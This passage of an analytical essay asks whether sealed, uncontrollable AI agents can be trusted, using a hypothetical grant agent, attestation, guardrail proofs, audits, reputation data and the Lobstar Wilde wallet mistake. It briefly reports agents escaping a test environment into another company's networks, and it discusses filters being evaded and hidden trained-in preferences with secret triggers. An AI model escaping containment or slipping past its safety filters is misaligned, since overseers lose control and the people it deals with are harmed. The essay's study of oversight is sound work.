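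But the same rule could stop people from building useful things. Suppose a free privacy tool works only because nobody controls it. Each year it is worth $100,000 to its users, causes $40,000 of harm, and earns its developer nothing. The public would be $60,000 better off with the tool, but a developer who has to pay the $40,000 won't release it. Storm's defenders make this argument about real software. Patrick Wilson of the Solana Policy Institute objected that, on the prosecution's theory, lawful work on a tool could become illegitimate once enough criminals used it. The Treasury has acknowledged that people can use mixers for legitimate financial privacy.

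Qu and colleagues add that the threat of liability may not deter people who act from ideology or malice, particularly if they can launch an agent cheaply and anonymously. In that case, strict rules would mostly discourage careful developers who identify themselves.

These are good reasons to limit liability for a release, but they don't justify making lack of control a complete defence. A court can ask what harm was foreseeable at launch and what a careful developer would have done about it. The law can also treat someone who publishes code differently from someone who launches an agent with money and accounts, much as the EU exempts non-commercial open-source software.

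The privacy argument is also weaker for the grant agent than for a mixer. Applicants benefit if the developer can't choose the winner, but they gain nothing from a false accusation that stays online forever. The developer could have allowed an independent arbitrator with no power over the award to remove statements about applicants, and listed this among the exceptions to non-interference. Hu and Rong describe a draft Ethereum standard, ERC-8183, that applies a similar check to payments by holding money in a smart contract until an evaluator confirms that the work meets the agreed terms.

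Another proposal is to make the agent itself answerable. Qu and colleagues consider giving agents a limited legal personality, so that a court could fine them or order them to carry insurance or post a bond. They warn that full personhood could shield the people behind an agent from liability. They would therefore let courts freeze or seize the agent's funds, and keep some liability for anyone who materially helps to deploy it or benefits from it. The grant agent's wallet may be empty once it has paid the $10,000 to applicant 6, so applicant 4 could win a judgment against the agent and collect nothing.

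## Deciding whether to trust the agent: why independence is not evidence of good conduct

Applicant 4 could only look for a remedy after the harm, but someone thinking of applying next year wants to know beforehand whether the grant agent will treat her fairly. The developer says she can trust the agent because the attestation proves that nobody can steer it. That doesn't follow, because the proof covers who can change the agent and doesn't show how the agent treats applicants.

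An agent is aligned if it pursues the goals and respects the limits it is meant to. It is trustworthy to the applicant if she can rely on it to behave well towards her. An agent that faithfully serves a crooked developer is aligned with the developer's aims but isn't trustworthy to the applicant.

The formula for non-interference requires only that the odds of each award stay the same whatever the operator does after launch. Suppose the developer takes a sealed agent that judges applications well and, before launching it, replaces its criteria with "pay whoever wrote the most words". The new agent satisfies the formula just as the old one did, so no test of non-interference can distinguish the good judge from the bad one.

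Control and conduct can therefore combine in any way:

| | Behaves well | Behaves badly |
|---|---|---|
| Operator can steer it | The operator deletes a false accusation within the hour | The operator names a friend as the winner |
| Operator can't steer it | The agent applies fair published criteria accurately | The agent keeps inventing accusations, and nobody can delete them |

### Rogue agents and sovereign agents

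Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, makes a related distinction between rogue and self-sovereign agents. His example of a rogue system is the group of OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment in 2026 and got into the networks of Hugging Face, an AI company. No human knew about this or approved it. But the agents' weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, where somebody could have shut them down, so Ball says they were not sovereign. A sovereign agent, in his sense, pays for its own computing and has no single location where a person could switch it off.

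Ball thinks some sovereign agents will do useful, lawful work and others will turn to crime, and he is very unsure about the mix. He opposes a complete ban because it would push the lawful ones towards crime. He wants every agent to have a permanent identifier, so that companies can refuse to deal with those that break the law. His proposal only makes sense if an agent's sovereignty doesn't show how it will behave.

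Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence for sovereign agents. At the first, a sponsor supplies the agent's accounts and computing. At the second, the agent earns its own money but still depends on one hosting company. At the third, it can copy itself, and at the fourth, it can modify itself. An agent could move through all four levels while treating people better, worse or no differently.

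The sealed grant agent does what its published program allows, and its host can switch it off, so it is neither rogue nor sovereign. It ranks near the bottom of Qu and colleagues' scale because it runs on a rented machine and gives away someone else's money. Its developer has proved only that the operator can't steer it.

### A 60% estimate that stays at 60%

Suppose that, before seeing the attestation, the applicant thinks there is a 60% chance that the agent would judge her fairly if nobody interfered. Let *a* be the share of fair agents whose developers can show a valid proof, and *b* the share of unfair agents whose developers can. After she sees the proof, her estimate should be

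P(fair given proof) = 0.6*a* / (0.6*a* + 0.4*b*).

If *a* and *b* are equal, they cancel and the answer is 60%, no matter how common the proof is or how hard the cryptography is to break. Equal shares are a sensible starting point because a fair agent and an unfair one can run on the same processor and pass the same checks.

The estimate can change if developers of fair and unfair agents seek the proof at different rates. If developers of fair agents get it twice as often (*a* = 30%, *b* = 15%), the estimate rises to 75%. This could happen if a valid proof requires published code, because a developer with an obviously rigged program would expect somebody to read the code. Developers who plan to take the money later through a private command also have no reason to build a program without one.

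The estimate falls to 43% if developers of unfair agents get the proof twice as often (*a* = 10%, *b* = 20%). A developer who has trained a hidden preference into the model has a good reason to want the proof, since it impresses applicants and stops anyone from removing the preference. So does a developer who expects complaints and wants to blame the agent. A careful developer may refuse to seal an agent so that they can fix its mistakes.

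The cost of running an enclave doesn't separate honest developers from dishonest ones. Jin and colleagues paid $0.192 an hour for a machine that could run their agent in an enclave, compared with $0.0104 for a small ordinary one. That is about $140 a month instead of $8, which a dishonest developer with $10,000 to divert can afford as easily as an honest one.

### The case for independence

Many people who build sealed agents would say that this misses the point, because it is the operator they fear. Hu and colleagues identified trust as the main motive for building these agents. They interviewed thirteen people with experience of deploying them, for 60 to 90 minutes each, and analysed ten recorded talks and panels by prominent figures in the field.

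One interviewee said that people in cryptocurrency markets trust an agent because its "private keys are held by agents, not humans, so it won't be dumped". Dumping is when an insider sells a large holding at once, which leaves everyone else with tokens worth much less. An insider can't do this without the key. Others distrusted companies that concentrate power in a few hands, and valued an agent that no single party could edit.

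The grant agent's eight applicants face a similar danger. The operator may have a friend among them, and may be open to bribes or threats. Once the agent is sealed, the operator can no longer act on any of these. The model may make mistakes, but it has no personal ties that would lead it to favor an applicant, unless somebody has trained a preference into it.

Independence also makes a published policy believable, because an operator who can't override the agent can't announce fair criteria and then ignore them. "People come and go, but an agent can keep executing the policy," another interviewee said. The same person valued being able to see every vote and payment on the blockchain and compare them with the proposal the community had approved. In his recorded talk, David Dao described DeepGov, a project in which AI "politicians" help allocate funds. The public can rerun each prediction and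 trace every edit to the principles the AI follows.

A commitment of this kind has value even if it doesn't improve the agent's judgement. Suppose an application takes $500 worth of work and, if the selection is fair, has a one-in-eight chance of winning $10,000. That chance is worth $1,250. If the applicant thinks there's a 70% chance that the operator has already chosen a friend, her application is worth 30% of $1,250, or $375, so she doesn't apply. Proof that the operator can't choose the winner could change her mind. An honest operator gains too, because good candidates who would have stayed away now apply.

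This argument gives good reasons to value independence, but it concerns the operator's conduct. The interviews also can't show that sealed agents treat people better than ordinary agents do. Hu and colleagues recruited through known developers and their contacts, and at least five of the thirteen interviewees worked for companies that supply decentralised computing. The study recorded what the interviewees believed and hoped, and did not compare losses from sealed and ordinary agents.

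One interviewee claimed that "AIs are not going to trick people like humans do", but in their own literature review, Hu and colleagues list deception among the known problems of language models, along with errors and bias. They also point out that "trustless" technology often just moves trust from people to code, hardware or governance.

### Commitments to bad policies

A commitment binds its maker to a bad policy as firmly as to a good one. If the grant agent's criteria turn out to penalise everyone who writes in a second language, the operator can't revise them, and next year's applicants will face them too. One of Hu and colleagues' interviewees reported a similar problem. Agents on the interviewee's app had published content that went against the community's norms, and nobody could delete it.

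The policy is also less definite than a commitment usually is. In one of the recorded talks, Tomasz Stanczak contrasted smart contracts, which follow strict rules with almost no mistakes, with language-model agents, which hallucinate and make surprising decisions. If a contract pays the applicant with the most votes, everyone can work out the outcome its maker has committed to. The grant agent's developer has committed only to letting a model interpret some criteria, and can't say in advance what it will decide.

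Hu and colleagues call this tension "trustless-versus-trustworthy". Sealing an agent removes the need to trust its operator, but the people who deal with it then have to trust the model, and nobody can step in when it goes wrong. Hu and colleagues also found that the developers hadn't fully anticipated many of the problems that arose. This is worse for a sealed agent, because its safeguards have to be in place at launch and can cover only the problems someone had thought of by then.

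### Weighing theft against failure

Whether independence makes the applicant safer depends on how much theft it prevents and how many corrections it prevents. Let *t* be the chance that an operator with control steals or diverts the award, *f* the chance that the agent itself fails badly, and *c* the share of those failures that a human with control would catch in time. Then

risk with control = *t* + *f*(1 − *c*)

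risk without control = *f*.

If *t* = 3%, *f* = 8% and *c* = 75% (illustrative figures), the risk with control is 3% plus a quarter of 8%, or 5%. Without control, it is 8%. In this example, the applicant is worse off dealing with the sealed agent, even though the proof is genuine.

The two risks are equal when *t* = *f* × *c*, which is 6% here. Someone who thinks operators steal more often than that should prefer the sealed agent. Changing the figures changes the answer:

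| Operator theft | Agent failure | Share caught | Risk with control | Risk without control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 75% | 5% | 8% |
| 6% | 8% | 75% | 8% | 8% |
| 10% | 8% | 75% | 12% | 8% |
| 3% | 8% | 25% | 9% | 8% |

The size of the losses also matters. Suppose a theft costs $10,000 but a failure costs only $4,000, because the money still goes to a reasonable project. Using the figures in the table's first row, the expected loss is then $380 with control and $320 without. Independence has the lower expected loss even though it makes a bad outcome more likely.

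The formula also overstates the benefit of independence, because it assumes that sealing the agent prevents all theft. A developer could still favour a friend through a hidden preference in the model or a well-rehearsed application. If sealing prevents only half of the thefts, the break-even rate doubles to 12%.

None of these rates comes from data. The builders whom Hu and colleagues interviewed were worried about theft, but the study doesn't estimate how often it happens. An applicant who knows the operator's reputation may be able to guess *t* reasonably well. The share of failures that a human would catch is harder to judge and easy to overestimate.

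### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away every token in its wallet by mistake. Its developer, who writes as pashpashpash, explained what happened in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. He had given the agent an X account and a wallet containing $50,000. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, identifies him as Nick Pash and reports that the agent's task was to turn this into $1 million, though Pash says he told it to be itself and have fun.

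Strangers created a cryptocurrency in the agent's name and gave it 5% of the supply. The agent got into the habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of this token and sending it to people who begged for money on X. The accident happened in stages:

1. A tool name longer than 200 characters made the model provider reject every request, and the session crashed.
2. The developer tried to repair the session, failed, and started a new one. The agent's notes survived, but the conversation was gone, along with the only record that the wallet already held the gift.
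3. He told the agent to read its old conversations. From these it picked up its habit of giving to beggars, but not the balance.
4. A man asked for 4 units of the currency Solana, about $320, to treat his uncle's tetanus.
5. The agent bought about $300 worth of its token, checked its balance only afterwards, found 52 million tokens, and treated all of them as the new purchase. It sent him everything.

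The developer valued the transfer at roughly $450,000, while the agent's post on X said $250,000. He found no sign of hacking or planted instructions. This is his own account of an incident that brought the agent a lot of attention, but it is detailed and doesn't flatter him.

Nothing in the account suggests that Lobstar Wilde ran in an enclave. The agent used the OpenClaw framework, and its developer could message it, read its files and restart it whenever he liked. So the case can't show that sealed agents fail more often. It does show that an agent can lose a large sum without any theft or manipulation, the two dangers that supporters of independence worry about most.

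It also shows how control can fail to help. The developer understood the software and had been working on the agent that day, but the transfer went through before he could stop it, so *c* in the formula was zero in this case. A human can catch a mistaken payment only if there is a delay before the money moves or a way to recover it afterwards.

An enclave wouldn't have prevented the loss. The attestation would have been equally valid before and after the transfer, because the program did what its code allowed. The crash might have been worse, since a sealed agent with no way to restart would have left the wallet inaccessible to everyone. With an automatic restart, the agent would have come back without the same piece of information.

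### Proving that a safety filter ran

Attestation can provide some evidence about an agent's conduct if the measured program includes a safeguard. One such safeguard is a guardrail, a filter that checks what an agent reads, writes or does and blocks whatever breaks its rules. Developers can easily claim to use one and then leave it out, so Jin and colleagues designed a system called proof-of-guardrail that lets users check. It puts the filter in a public wrapper program, which the hardware measures before the developer's private agent loads. The wrapper makes a relay the agent's only route to a language model, and the filter checks every input, tool call and output that passes through the relay. Each reply comes with a fresh attestation covering the user's message and the response.

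Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw agents on Amazon's Nitro enclaves and then tried to get around its checks. They altered a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, one random byte of the attestation in 100, and the reply shown to the user in another 100, and the checks detected every change.

The researchers reported that the enclave slowed the agent by 34% on average, with measurements ranging from 25% for writing replies in one test to 38% in another. Creating the attestation took another tenth of a second, and checking it took about five milliseconds. A person chatting with the agent would probably tolerate these delays.

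The filter was much less reliable than the proof. Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, on a public collection of chatbot conversations. The model caught 54% of the unsafe cases, and 41% of its alarms were false. A second filter, which checks facts by searching the web, caught 81% of false statements but wrongly flagged 39% of true ones.

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 replies and 50 are unsafe. At its measured rate, the filter stops 27 of the unsafe replies and lets 23 through, each with a valid attestation. Since it also blocks some safe replies, about 2.6% of the replies that get through are unsafe, compared with 5% before filtering. The proof therefore gives users some evidence about the agent's conduct, but only as much as the filter's accuracy supports.

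The filter's code has to be public so that users can read it, which lets a malicious developer test harmful text against a copy until some gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that gets past its filter and misleads its readers while showing them a valid proof. They say that proof-of-guardrail should not be "interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety", and advise users to insist on filters that researchers have tested widely.

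Two details of the experiment weaken the proof further. Llama Guard ran outside the enclave, through OpenRouter, so the attestation showed that the program had requested a verdict but not that the right model had produced it. In the Telegram version, the attestation also left out the user's message. In one demonstration, a user asked whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new token and the agent advised against it, but the hardware signed only a hash of the advice, not of the question.

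Rules that ordinary code can enforce are stronger evidence of how an agent will behave, because they don't depend on a model's judgement. The grant agent's published program could allow only one payment, of exactly $10,000, to one of eight wallets registered before the deadline. An applicant who used attestation to verify that the agent runs this code would know that it can't send the money to a stranger or empty a larger fund, but not whether it will pick the right one of the eight.

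### Audits tied to the same weights

Testing a model can provide evidence about its judgement, but only if the tested model is the one the user is dealing with. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to guarantee this when the model's owner and the auditor don't trust each other. The owner doesn't want to reveal the weights, and the auditor doesn't want to reveal the test questions, because the owner could train the model to answer them.

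Both sides encrypt their material and send it into an enclave, which runs the test. The signed result goes into a public log with hashes of the weights, the test code and the questions. When the owner later offers the model to users, another enclave loads it, compares its hash with the one in the log, and runs it only if the two match. Each response comes with a record linking it to the user's prompt, the model and the model's score. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such records in court to prove that the model driving the car had passed its audit.

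Their prototype used a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, small enough for the enclave's memory. In a test of toxic output, the compressed model failed in 2.4% of cases and the full-precision version in 2.6%. On a test of general knowledge, it scored 51.4%, against 58.9% for the other. The enclave was expensive:

| Where the model ran | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
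|---|---|---|
| Enclave, ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| No enclave, same number of processor cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| No enclave, graphics processor | $0.12 | 202 |

Most of the overhead comes from running a language model without a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect that newer graphics processors with enclave support could reduce it to a factor of about five. For an award made once a year, even the prototype's overhead would be acceptable.

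The applicant would learn more about the grant agent's conduct from such an audit than from any proof of independence, if the questions resembled the agent's job. An auditor could write hundreds of invented applications, have experienced reviewers rank them, and measure how often the model agreed with the reviewers. A score for toxic language would give the applicant very little information about how the agent judges applications.

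The audit also covers only the model, but an agent's instructions, tools and memory affect its conduct too. Schnabl and colleagues start every session with empty memory so that nothing carries over from one user to the next. The grant agent keeps notes from year to year, so a model that passed its audit may behave differently once those notes accumulate. The auditor would have to test the complete agent, including its starting memory, and repeat the test as the memory grows. Most tests would still miss hidden preferences that only a secret trigger activates.

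### Track records

An agent's past conduct is evidence of how the whole agent behaves under real conditions, and attestation can strengthen that evidence. An ordinary agent may have a good record only because its operator corrected it, or may have earned that record before the operator changed the model. A sealed agent whose measurement has stayed the same has at least run the same program throughout, so its record is better evidence of how it will behave.

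Short records are still weak evidence. An agent that fails on 8% of awards has about a 19% chance (0.92²⁰) of making twenty without a failure. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the applicant would need about 300 awards without a failure. A developer could also launch five copies of the 8% agent and advertise whichever has a clean record after twenty awards. The chance that at least one copy has a clean record is about 65%.

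The kind of task matters too. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk jobs. The paper defines reputation as a public, verifiable history of reliability, and trust as a private threshold that depends on what is at stake. If an agent correctly made a hundred $5 payments to people who had already won something, that wouldn't show it can choose fairly among eight strangers.

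Public ratings are unreliable at present. ERC-8004 is a standard for Ethereum and similar blockchains that lets agents register an identity and collect feedback. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied its use on three blockchains up to May 2026. They looked for Sybil behaviour, in which one party creates many accounts and uses them together:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
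|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations with a valid file and a working service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers showing coordinated Sybil behaviour | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback after removing those reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that the reputation registry can't work as a sign of trustworthiness in its current form. Ratings use scales that nobody can compare, few relate to a verifiable transaction, and faking them costs very little. An applicant would learn more by asking previous applicants, especially unsuccessful ones, whether the agent's reasons matched what they had written.

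### Stakes and a way to correct mistakes

Proof is one of six bases for trust between agents in a classification by Hu and Rong. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) lists them as brief, claim, proof, stake, reputation and constraint. A stake is money that somebody loses if the agent misbehaves. One of Hu and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that an agent has no body to feel pain and that penalties don't affect it as they affect people, so the money has to be the developer's.

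Unlike the rent for an enclave, a stake costs a developer more if its agent is bad. Suppose an independent arbitrator holds $20,000 of the developer's money and pays it to the applicants if the agent fails badly (all figures are illustrative). The expected loss per award is $1,600 for a developer whose agent fails badly 8% of the time and $200 for one whose agent does so 1% of the time. If making the award is worth $500 to each developer, only the second will put up the money. In the earlier notation, the stake makes *a* larger than *b*, which raises the applicant's estimate above 60%.

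Having developers stake money on their agents works only if they know roughly how often those agents fail, and an overconfident developer may stake the money on a bad agent. The stake also has to be large enough to deter deliberate cheating. If planting a preference is worth $10,000 to the developer and the chance of exposure is 40%, the developer must stand to lose more than $25,000. Even a badly judged stake leaves some money for the people the agent harms.

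The applicant should also ask who can correct the agent. Hu and colleagues argue that a kill switch defeats the purpose of a trustless system because it leaves a person in control. That is true if the operator holds the switch and can use it to bargain over the award. It needn't be true if people with no tie to the operator hold a switch that can stop a payment but never redirect it. Their interviewees suggested versions of this, such as human "counselors" who can veto risky actions, or a group that has to agree before anyone can freeze an agent.

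For the grant agent, the program could hold each award for a week while three independent arbitrators looked for serious errors. If they caught three quarters of the failures, as the operator did in the earlier calculation, and could not steal the money, the risk would be 2%, compared with 5% under the operator's control and 8% with nobody in control. If they also wrongly blocked 1% of sound awards, the total risk would be about 3%.

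On Spore.fun, where agents issue tokens to support themselves, the developers added a switch that stops an agent after its market value has fallen for two weeks. The switch removes unpopular agents, but an agent that grew rich by deceiving its buyers would keep running. For the grant agent, the trigger should be a specific fault, such as a false statement about an applicant or a payment that contradicts the published criteria. A blocked award should return the money to the funder without a second selection. Otherwise, the arbitrators could keep blocking winners until a friend was selected.
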